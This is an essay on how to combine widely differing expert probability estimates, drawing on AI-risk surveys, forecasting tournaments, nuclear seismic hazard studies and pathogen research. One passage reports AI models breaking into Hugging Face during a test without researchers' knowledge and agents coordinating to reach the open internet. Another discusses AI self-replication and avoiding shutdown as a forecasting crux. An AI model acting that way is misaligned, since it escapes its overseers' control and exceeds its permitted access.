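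The analyst then scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert whose 90% ranges miss seven true values out of ten scores close to zero. Informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrower. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score, then takes a weighted linear average of the experts' probability distributions for the questions of interest.

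Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested whether performance weights work on new questions. For each of 33 studies, they calculated weights from 80% of the questions with known answers, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 530 experts and 580 questions, and performance weights did better in 42 of 49 studies.

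They won by being more informative. Their average statistical accuracy on the test questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but Colson and Cooke had found them about twice as informative, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. Narrower ranges may be worth the lower accuracy to an engineer who needs a usable estimate, but may not be to a party worried about the far end of the range.

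Averaging the experts' middle estimates typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as those from performance-weighted distributions, and 1.46 times as large as those from equally weighted ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining the whole distributions, rather than from weighting them by performance. In the salmonella example, the average of the middle estimates was 533, while both kinds of combined distribution had a median close to 200.

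### The dispute over performance weights

*Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008) asked whether performance weights give experts an incentive to report honestly and whether the weights work on new questions. Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage, but it was no longer significant when they expanded the set to 40. In his reply, Cooke (2008) called performance on new questions the most important issue Clemen raised.

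Colson and Cooke argue that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. They imagine a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often, and two experts who put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%. The experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the group's probability of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert appears to have done four times as well as the second. The group's probability of heads rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the missing tail. The reverse happens if the analyst removes a head. The test therefore always shifts weight towards whichever expert was worse on the missing question.

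Their own test has weaknesses too. With ten questions, it leaves only two for each comparison, and it scores the result by the same measure that sets the weights. Eggstaff and colleagues had earlier used a different measure and found the performance-weighted median closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. But these predictions came from re-splitting the same 62 studies, so they are far from independent. Cooke and colleagues provided better evidence that experts differ in skill. They randomly shuffled the answers among each panel's members, and the shuffled panels almost never showed differences between experts as large as those in the real panels.

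Performance weights have done better than equal weights on average, but not for every panel. In one of the 33 studies, they did worse however many questions the analyst used to set them. They also suit A and B poorly. Statistical accuracy typically varies by a factor of about 10,000 within a panel of five experts who answer ten questions. With only two parties, the method would often give nearly all the weight to one of them, based on questions about something other than the catastrophe.

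### From common events to rare ones

All these studies measure accuracy on events that happen fairly often. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), which combines language models' forecasts with forecasts from other sources, warns that its improvements are in accuracy, not in the quality of the resulting decisions. When probabilities are small, a forecast can score well and still lead to a bad decision. If the true probability of a catastrophe is 2%, the expected Brier score of a 0.1% forecast is only 0.0004 worse than that of a 2% forecast, whereas extremizing improved the scores in Baron and colleagues' test by between 0.016 and 0.057. Yet if the threshold for acting is 1%, the 0.1% forecast leads to the wrong decision.

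Baron and colleagues justify the Brier score by assuming that forecast users have decision thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 100%. On that assumption, the method with the best score also leads to the best decisions. Parties who face a possible catastrophe have thresholds close to zero. In that range, an average of forecasts could perform badly without much effect on its score.

A tournament also needs many questions to test small probabilities. If 80 independent events each have a 1% probability, there is a 45% chance that none of them happens. If each has a 0.1% probability, the chance is 92%. So the results of a tournament that size often wouldn't show whether 1% or 0.1% was the better forecast. At 0.1% each, a tournament would need about 3,000 independent events for a 95% chance that at least one happens.

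Researchers also have to decide how to treat a forecast of exactly zero, since its log odds are infinite. The 2022 study of the Good Judgment Project replaced zeros with 1%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), which used forecasts from the project's most accurate members, replaced them with 0.1%. Peng and colleagues set the group's probability to zero if any model's forecast is zero and none is 100%. If A said zero and B said 20%, their geometric average would be 4.8%, 1.6% or zero under these three conventions, though the choice hardly matters for common events.

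### How people respond to conflicting advice

A and B may not average their credences when they hear each other's figures. In a typical experiment on advice, people answer a question, see someone else's answer, and may then revise their own. They usually move less than halfway towards the other answer. The psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger called this egocentric discounting in 2000 and suggested that it happens because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's.

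Suppose A and B each move 30% of the way towards the other. If they think in percentage points, A ends at 6.1% and B at 14.1%. Both are above the 5% threshold, so they agree to hold back even though they still disagree about the probability. If they think in log odds, A ends at 0.8% and B at 5.6%, so only B still wants to hold back. Experiments with ordinary factual questions, such as the dates of historical events, give little evidence of which scale people would use for a small risk.

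Conflicting advice can leave a third party who must decide on it unsure what probability to use, a point for which Yang cites work by Laure Cabantous, among others. An official might hear 0.2% from one adviser and 20% from another, or hear both say "somewhere between 0.2% and 20%". The worst-case rule treats the two situations alike, but people often don't. Michael Smithson found in 1999 that people tend to prefer advisers who agree on a vague estimate to advisers who give precise but conflicting ones, a preference he named conflict aversion. Cabantous found a similar pattern among professional insurers, who tended to charge more to cover a risk when their advisers disagreed than when the advisers agreed on a range.

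In experiments published in 2012, Aurélien Baillon, Cabantous and Peter Wakker found that advisers who express certainty get extra weight. An adviser who wants to influence the official therefore has a reason to sound more certain than the evidence justifies. A and B could reduce this temptation by submitting a joint report that gives a range of probabilities. But if the official is averse to conflicting advice, a joint report may also make the project look safer than two separate reports would.

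## Surveys of AI risk estimates and attempts to close the gap

Real estimates of the danger from advanced AI differ about as much as A's and B's. In 2023, eleven people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe this century spent eight weeks discussing the question with eleven who were worried. At the end, the sceptics' median estimate was 0.12% and the other group's was 20%. Larger surveys have mostly produced medians between 5% and 25%, but the answers vary with how researchers choose respondents and which event they ask about.

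### Recent surveys

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in existential risk work, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. The question covered every cause, not only AI, and people understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be a bad outcome.

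*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Specialists who rated "dangerous capabilities", such as deception and weapons design, gave an average probability of 21.5% that these would lead to catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adopted new safeguards. With cost-effective precautions, the figure fell to 12%. Losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

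This was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see the panel's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the specialists completed all three. They still disagreed sharply about how probable the worst outcomes were.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors of machine learning papers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received replies from about 10%, and analyzed 1,580 responses. Respondents' mean estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 18.3%, and the median was 10%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives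 the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%.

The median had doubled since the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), while the mean had risen by only about two percentage points.

| Survey | People surveyed | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, by 2100 | 25% | 34% |
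| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities, by 2030 | – | 21.5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (1,321 answered this question) | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% | 16.2% |

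The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a standing panel called LEAP, which puts questions about AI to experts and to superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In late spring 2026, it asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that would kill at least 10% of humanity, according to Insider.gr's summary of a Bloomberg article. The panel also asks about political harm. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the experts see a roughly 25% chance that two of eight large democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

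Panelists sometimes forecast what other members will say, and these forecasts are easy to misread. The average expert thought that 23% of panelists would describe AI in 2030 as closest to a "rapid progress" scenario, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23% probability. An expert could give the same answer while being certain that most panelists would not choose that description. After a reader pointed out the problem, FRI reworded the result in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*.

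### Who answers, and what they assume

People who have thought hard about AI risk know more about it than most researchers do, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried. One summit attendee complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views, and had circulated essays promoting some of those views before the survey. An organiser agreed about the invitations but thought the essays had less influence than the attendee supposed.

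A survey's average estimate can be higher when respondents are interested in the subject, even if they aren't experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean in 2023. Self-selection may not explain the whole difference, because the question had also changed slightly and more than two years had passed.

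Uneven response rates can distort a survey's average. Suppose 90% of a field puts the risk at 2% and 10% puts it at 30%, so the true mean is 4.8%. If the worried members are three times as likely to answer a survey, they make up a quarter of the respondents, and the mean rises to 9%. A group that holds back when the mean exceeds 5% would then do so only because of who replied. The median would stay at 2%. In the AI Impacts survey, nine in ten of those invited did not answer, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Nobody knows whether these gaps raised or lowered the average.

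*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 models made by 33 developers. The median was 10.0%, and nine in ten fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among researchers. But the models probably learned from the same published surveys, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

To decide whether to proceed, A and B need to know the probability of catastrophe if they do. Most surveys instead ask how likely a catastrophe is overall, which includes the chance that governments or companies will stop in time. Someone who thinks an unrestricted AI project has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, but expects governments to block nine such projects in ten, could honestly answer 2%. It would be a mistake to use that 2% as a reason not to block the project.

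Public estimates by individuals can also be hard to combine. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three from people who work or have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving said about 50%, without giving a period. Marcus Williams reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because the periods and assumptions differ, averaging the three figures would not give the probability of any event they had in mind.

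### When the mean and the median disagree

Suppose the researchers in the 2023 survey had to decide together on a project that gains 1 if it goes well and loses 9 in a catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of proceeding is 1 − 10p, which is positive only when p is below 10%. The median estimate was 5%, which makes the project worth 0.5, so a majority would vote to proceed. But the mean estimate was 16.2%, so the respondents' valuations would average −0.62. The average is negative because the most worried respondents expect to lose far more than the others expect to gain.

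The mean and median lead to different decisions here whenever the loss is between about 5 and 19 times the gain. By December 2024 the median had reached 10%, so the same vote would be close to a tie. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and anyone who answered exactly 10% would be indifferent at the 10% threshold and could tip the result. A decision based on the mean, which was then 18.3%, would still be to reject the project.

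In Jones's economic model, a planner with a risk aversion coefficient of 2 would accept up to a 29% chance of extinction in return for AI that brought faster growth and halved mortality. The summit survey's median estimate of 25% is below that limit, and its mean of 34% is above it. The comparison is rough because Jones's catastrophe kills everyone, while the summit question included other outcomes.

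Some AI Impacts respondents answered 0% and others 100%, so a geometric average would depend on how someone adjusted those answers. For three people at the 2024 quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%, the linear average is 12% and the geometric average is 6.7%, on either side of the 10% threshold. The median is hard to shift by exaggerating, as is the result of a majority vote, but it does not reflect how high the most worried quarter's estimates are.

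### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, FRI tested whether discussion would bring such estimates closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI or other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams that also read another team's arguments. FRI offered rewards for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

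AI experts and superforecasters did little to persuade each other about the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert ended with a probability of 3%, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

If the threshold for holding back were a 5% risk of extinction, the median members of both groups would proceed, even though one thinks extinction is about eight times as likely as the other does. At a 1% threshold, one would proceed and the other would hold back. The linear average of their estimates is 1.7% and the geometric average is 1.1%, so acting on either average would lead them both to hold back at the 1% threshold.

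The superforecasters and AI experts often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years, so near-term results could not easily show which group was right about extinction. In 2025 FRI scored the short-term questions that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the AI experts in 2030, but it did so in July 2025. But across all the questions the groups were about equally accurate, and more accurate participants did not give clearly higher or lower estimates of existential risk.

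The tournament gives A and B little basis for setting their weights by each side's forecasting record. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are some reason to listen to them on how soon powerful systems will arrive, but a forecaster can be right about that and still be wrong about whether people will keep those systems under control.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The tournament had shown that experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI, but not why. In April and May 2023, FRI ran a smaller project on AI alone to try to find out. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project.

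The researchers recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The concerned group had eleven experts, found through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

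They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median | Linear average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10% | 25% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
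| After | 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log odds. The averages of the final medians are close to those for A and B, and at a 5% threshold the two averages again lead to opposite decisions. They are not estimates for AI researchers in general, because the organisers chose the participants for their disagreement and made the groups equal in size.

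Persuasion may not explain all of the small change in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them explained that policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which made them more hopeful that people would respond to the danger. Such a response could lower the overall probability of catastrophe without making an unrestricted project any safer.

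Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle either. When FRI published the tournament's results in July 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander noted that many participants had probably never met the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and had to discuss them alongside a dozen other subjects. That explanation fits the smaller project poorly, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well in follow-up surveys. Given the hours the sceptics spent, it is also hard to argue that they had not looked at the case. Longer discussion or different people might have produced more agreement, but with only 22 participants, the project can't show how much.

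### Questions that might have changed their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. They estimated the probability of each answer, and the probability of existential catastrophe if that answer was correct. Rosenberg and colleagues could then calculate how far apart a sceptic and a concerned participant would be, on average, once both knew the answer.

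One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without it. On average, learning the answer would narrow the median pair's gap by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

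Even a fairly informative answer may not change a decision. To explain the scale of their results, Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples of questions between 5% and 10% as informative as being told whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In the first, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% sees a 20% chance of good news that would lower their estimate to 6.2%; otherwise it rises to 29.7%. In the second, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% sees a 20% chance of bad news that would raise their estimate to 3.37%; otherwise it falls to 0.41%. If each would hold back only when their estimate exceeded 5%, neither would act differently whatever they learned. If the threshold were 3%, bad news would persuade the sceptic to hold back.

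The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were about whether researchers were learning to give AI systems the goals they intended. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Evidence about the economic effects of AI, a frequent subject of public debate, would have changed neither group's views much.

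Both groups would also have changed their estimates if their peers had changed theirs. This might be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests there is new evidence. It could also make disagreement harder to end if each person waits for the others to change first.

A reader of the study found the METR question unclear because avoiding shutdown could mean renting computers from several companies and keeping copies of the AI system on each, or it could mean breaking into secure computing centres, which would be much harder. A and B would have the same problem if they promised to hold back after such a finding, since they would first have to agree on what counted as one.

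Sceptics may now be getting some of the demonstrations they asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers' knowledge. OpenAI and METR later described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, according to Insider.gr. The incident falls short of the finding the participants specified, because the models did not have to show that they could survive on their own and resist being switched off. It is still closer to what sceptics said they would accept than anything available in 2023.

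### Where the two sides part

The two groups in the 2023 project agreed on more than their risk estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They also gave fairly similar probabilities, 30% and 40% respectively, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low human wellbeing.

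The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed mainly about timing and about what powerful AI would do. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and thought that killing every human would remain difficult. The concerned group compared the arrival of powerful AI to the arrival of humans on new continents, where many large mammals soon went extinct.

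Those dates call for some caution, because two people who expect the same future could give different dates if they disagree about what counts as humans being in charge. For example, a reader asked whether humans would still be in charge if they followed the advice of AI systems that truly served their interests, or if they gradually merged with machines.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the causes of disagreement about AI in statements from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to separate each argument into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and value judgments. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk by different speakers to find conflicting premises.

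The conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs. Of the underlying conflicts, 40% were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts and 11% about values. In one comparison, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thought that AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thought that a single failure might leave no chance to recover.

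This makes shared values a reasonable starting point for studying the dispute. But it does not show that the speakers share a decision threshold, because a podcast guest may never have to say how large a risk is worth taking. Speakers also leave many value judgments unstated. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in missing premises, and two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. The reviewers could confirm that a premise fitted the argument, but not that the speaker believed it.

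### How one survey produced 1.6%, 10% and 19%

In 2022 the choice of average became part of a dispute about charitable funding. The Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for essays that would change its mind about AI. It said, for example, that it would change its plans substantially if it came to believe that the probability of catastrophe from an AI system beyond human control was as low as 3%. One entrant argued that the probability was about 1.6%.

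The entrant had asked 42 people, 14 of whom called themselves experts, to estimate the probabilities of six steps that might lead from powerful AI to catastrophe. The steps came from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and included whether developers could build such systems, whether making them safe would be much harder than making them dangerous, and whether their pursuit of power would permanently disempower humanity. Multiplying the six probabilities gives an estimate for the whole sequence.

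The analysis repeatedly drew a random survey answer for each step and multiplied these together, rather than multiplying each person's own answers. A single low answer is enough to make the product small. About a third of the results were below 1%, and 7.6% were above 35%. Their geometric mean was about 1.6%, and their arithmetic mean was 9.65%. If the Future Fund had acted on this survey, the choice of mean would have decided whether the estimate was low enough to change its plans.

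The result also depended on when the author took the average. Multiplying the geometric averages of the answers to each step gave 18.7%. Using linear averages instead gave 9.74%, almost the same as the linear average of the random results. With A and B's 5% threshold, the same 42 people's answers would support proceeding under one calculation and holding back under the other three.

Critics objected that the 1.6% could not be the probability of catastrophe. The author had described the results as a range of worlds we might live in, with a 7.6% chance of a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone would contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, which is more than 1.6%. Another critic imagined a button that pays $80 if an event happens and costs $20 if it doesn't, where the event's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall probability is 25%, so pressing the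 button is worth $5 on average. The geometric average of the odds gives a probability of 9%, which would make pressing it look like a losing bet.

Some readers thought geometric averaging was a reasonable default for combining the opinions of equally trustworthy people. But the author made thousands of artificial forecasts by mixing different people's answers, then treated these forecasts as possible worlds. The rules of probability require a linear average over possible worlds. The parties may instead treat the forecasts as opinions and choose a geometric average, for the reasons Dietrich gives, but then the author can't say that we probably live in a low-risk world.

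The author replied that the choice of average was a side issue, and admitted being unsure whether there was a principled reason to prefer the geometric mean. The main point was that a single figure leaves out useful information. Suppose houses in a neighbourhood have an average 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that the houses a careless electrician wired have a 50% risk and the rest have a 1% risk, so no house has a 10% risk. A homeowner should find out who did the wiring, and then either rewire the house or stop worrying.

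This is a good reason to investigate before acting, but it does not justify the 1.6% figure. For the average risk to be 10%, the careless electrician must have wired about 18% of the houses. The geometric average for the neighbourhood is then about 2.3%. An insurer who charged for a 2.3% risk would soon go bankrupt, because one house in ten would burn down each year.

It's also unclear whether a survey of this kind can reveal separate low-risk and high-risk worlds. One reader imagined two respondents who both answer 50%. The first thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss. The second thinks the problem is either very easy or almost impossible, with equal probability, and that more research could show which. Their answers are identical, so the Future Fund can't use any average of the answers to work out how much that research would be worth.

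### Are these probabilities worth averaging?

A more basic objection is that nobody knows enough for any of these figures to mean much. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. He nevertheless called 10% a reasonable estimate, as International Business Times Australia reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. There is no record of similar catastrophes to check such estimates against, so an average of them may reflect only how optimistic or pessimistic the respondents feel.

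The surveys give this objection some support. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio notes that the surveyors could not fully explain the 56-year gap. If wording can shift an answer by half a century, a change from 5% to 10% in the median estimate of extinction may be weak evidence about the danger.

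The best reply is that parties must act whether or not they have good numbers. If A and B share a 5% threshold and go ahead, they are acting as if the probability of catastrophe is below 5%, even if they refuse to estimate it. The lack of evidence also weakens an estimate of 0.1% as much as one of 20%. Stating a figure at least lets others ask what it assumes and what would change it. The 2023 participants learned from their figures that they agreed about the arrival of powerful AI but disagreed about what would follow.

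This reply gives each party a reason to estimate the risk, but not a reason to trust the average of everyone's estimates. A survey mean of 18.3% should not be treated as more exact than the answers behind it. Its main use is to show that many informed people put the risk above a given threshold, and asking them why may be more helpful than calculating the mean more precisely.

Sometimes a rough estimate is enough to act on. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project considered even a 1% risk high. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. With thresholds that low, the parties could agree to hold back until they had better safeguards, before settling whose estimate was right.

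## Reactor earthquakes and pathogen research: two earlier disputes

Before the dispute about AI, institutions had to act on expert estimates of risk that differed by orders of magnitude. In the 1980s and 1990s, American regulators had to decide how strong an earthquake nuclear plants in the eastern United States should withstand. They set a numerical limit and spent years improving how they combined the estimates. In 2014 the US government had to decide whether to keep paying for experiments that could make influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals. It stopped the funding and asked for a better estimate, but never received one in the form it wanted.

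### Two studies of the same reactors

Seismic hazard is the annual probability that shaking at a site exceeds a given strength. Large earthquakes in the eastern United States are too rare for engineers to estimate it from past earthquakes alone, so they rely on experts' judgments about where earthquakes start, how often they occur and how quickly the shaking fades with distance. In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made such estimates for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) made them for the power companies. The two studies' mean hazards differed greatly at most sites, although their medians were much closer.

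One cause was a single member of Livermore's panel of five ground-motion experts. According to *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991*, a Department of Energy document, Livermore recognised that this expert's input could dominate the highest estimates, particularly for plants built on rock. Critics questioned the expert's model, which used measurements from the western United States to predict shaking in the east. The document also raises the opposite concern about EPRI's study, that it may have understated the uncertainty about how shaking fades with distance.

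To see how one expert can have this effect, suppose four experts put the annual chance of dangerous shaking at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 in 100,000, and a fifth puts it at 100 in 100,000.

| Chances in 100,000 a year | First four experts | All five experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.25 | 21 |
| Median | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Geometric mean | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The fifth expert multiplies the mean by 17 but raises the median by only a fifth.

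An expert can also raise the mean just by being very unsure. Suppose they are 90% confident that the true figure is within a factor of ten of their median estimate. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their mean is 2.7 times their median. If the 90% range widens to a factor of 100 either way, their mean is 50 times their median.

If each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the probability of dangerous shaking is the mean of their estimates, 21 in 100,000. A regulator who uses the median gets a more stable number but ignores how high the risk would be if the fifth expert were right. As an interim compromise for its own sites, the Department of Energy started from the median because of its stability and multiplied it by a correction factor to approximate the mean. It expected later work to show that this compromise had been too cautious.

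### The seismic committee's process

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then sponsored the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that differences in results usually came from how the studies were run, not from the science. It therefore recommended a procedure instead of a formula.

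Under this procedure, everyone works from the same data. At workshops, the experts hear scientists argue for competing models. They must then act as evaluators, giving weight to any model that the evidence supports, even one they would not choose themselves. They make estimates, see how these affect the calculated hazard, question one another and revise. A person or small team called the integrator combines the results and takes responsibility for them. Studies come in four levels, depending on how much is at stake and how contentious the subject is.

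The integrator tries to represent the centre, body and range of opinion that the scientific community would hold if all its members had seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions. Budnitz and colleagues distinguish this from stronger kinds of consensus, in which every expert accepts the same model or the same probabilities. The experts only have to agree that the combined distribution fairly represents informed opinion. They can keep their own views, as A and B do when they act on a group probability.

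In the invented example, equal weighting gives the fifth expert's view 20% of the total. If the integrator judges that only one informed scientist in a hundred would share it, that view's weight falls to 1% and the mean falls from 21 to about 2.2 in 100,000. Cooke's method would instead base the weights on how well the experts answer questions with known answers.

But the share of scientists who would hold a view isn't the probability that it is right. Scientists who trained together and read the same papers may share a mistake. The integrator also has to guess what people who never attended the workshops would have thought if they had. An integrator who finds the fifth expert's model unconvincing could easily underestimate how many scientists would support it.

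A National Academies review panel thought the committee's most important message was that careful choice of experts and skilful facilitation improve the result. The committee expected its procedures to yield stable results. That is useful to a regulator, who doesn't want a plant's safety case to depend on which contractor ran the study. But two teams following the same procedure could reach the same wrong answer.

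The committee also separated two kinds of uncertainty, as the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* explains: aleatory uncertainty, which is the chance variation in earthquakes, and epistemic uncertainty, which is about which model is correct and may shrink with research. Keeping them separate lets the regulator see whether a figure of 21 in 100,000 comes from five experts who agree or from one whose estimate is far above the rest.

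### What the regulator requires

The NRC first based its limit on the median. According to NRC's *Issue 199*, Regulatory Guide 1.165 set the design earthquake at the level of shaking with a median annual probability of 1 in 100,000. The NRC took this figure from the calculated hazards at 29 existing sites, in effect asking new plants to match the protection of existing ones.

This kind of comparison makes the choice of average less important. If a high-estimating expert had raised the calculated hazard by the same factor at every site, a limit based on the mean would have risen equally, and the design earthquake would not have changed. The choice still matters when the expert's effect on the hazard differs between sites, as it did between rock sites and others.

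EPRI's *Program on Technology Innovation* (2005) notes that the limit also still relied on hazard results published in 1989 and 1994. In 2007 the NRC issued another guide, Regulatory Guide 1.208, which uses mean hazards, so the most worried experts' estimates now count in proportion to how high they are. By then, however, others had examined the weight that the committee's process gave those experts.

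Federal regulations require an applicant to address uncertainty about earthquakes through a suitable analysis, such as a probabilistic one, but don't prescribe an average. NRC's *NUREG-2117, Rev. 1* presents the committee's guidance as a response to that requirement. Between 2008 and 2011, scientists used the committee's second most demanding level of study to build one regional model of earthquake sources. PreventionWeb's *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities* says the model includes the range of technical interpretations in the wider community. The former rivals sponsored it together, and it replaced the models that industry and government had used since the late 1980s, according to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*. The NRC then asked existing plants to re-evaluate their hazards, and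 was still issuing assessments of individual sites in September 2025, as its *Seismic Activities Related to the Process for the Ongoing Assessment* shows.

The rule in this dispute was first a median and later a linear average, with a procedure for choosing the inputs. The parties did not fully share values, since power companies pay for stronger plants while neighbours bear much of the harm if a plant fails. But because the regulator set the limit, the companies and the regulator's scientists could work on the hazard without first agreeing how much risk was worth taking.

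Experience can't show which study was closer to the truth. If each site had a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of shaking beyond its design, the chance of seeing this even once at sixty sites over thirty years, or 1,800 site-years, would be about 2%. At 1 in 10,000, it would be about 16%. In 2011 an earthquake in Virginia briefly shook the North Anna plant harder than its design assumed, and the plant shut down safely. That is some evidence for the higher probability, but it is a single event, and it also shows that exceeding the design doesn't necessarily cause a disaster.

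### One in a thousand, or once in 33 billion years

In 2012 two research groups published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The work was meant to help public health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared that an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used past accidents to estimate the risk that a laboratory infection would start a pandemic. American laboratories that handled dangerous agents at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four levels, had reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. In models, the chance that an infection with a transmissible influenza virus would spread worldwide was 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance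 of a pandemic for each laboratory-year.

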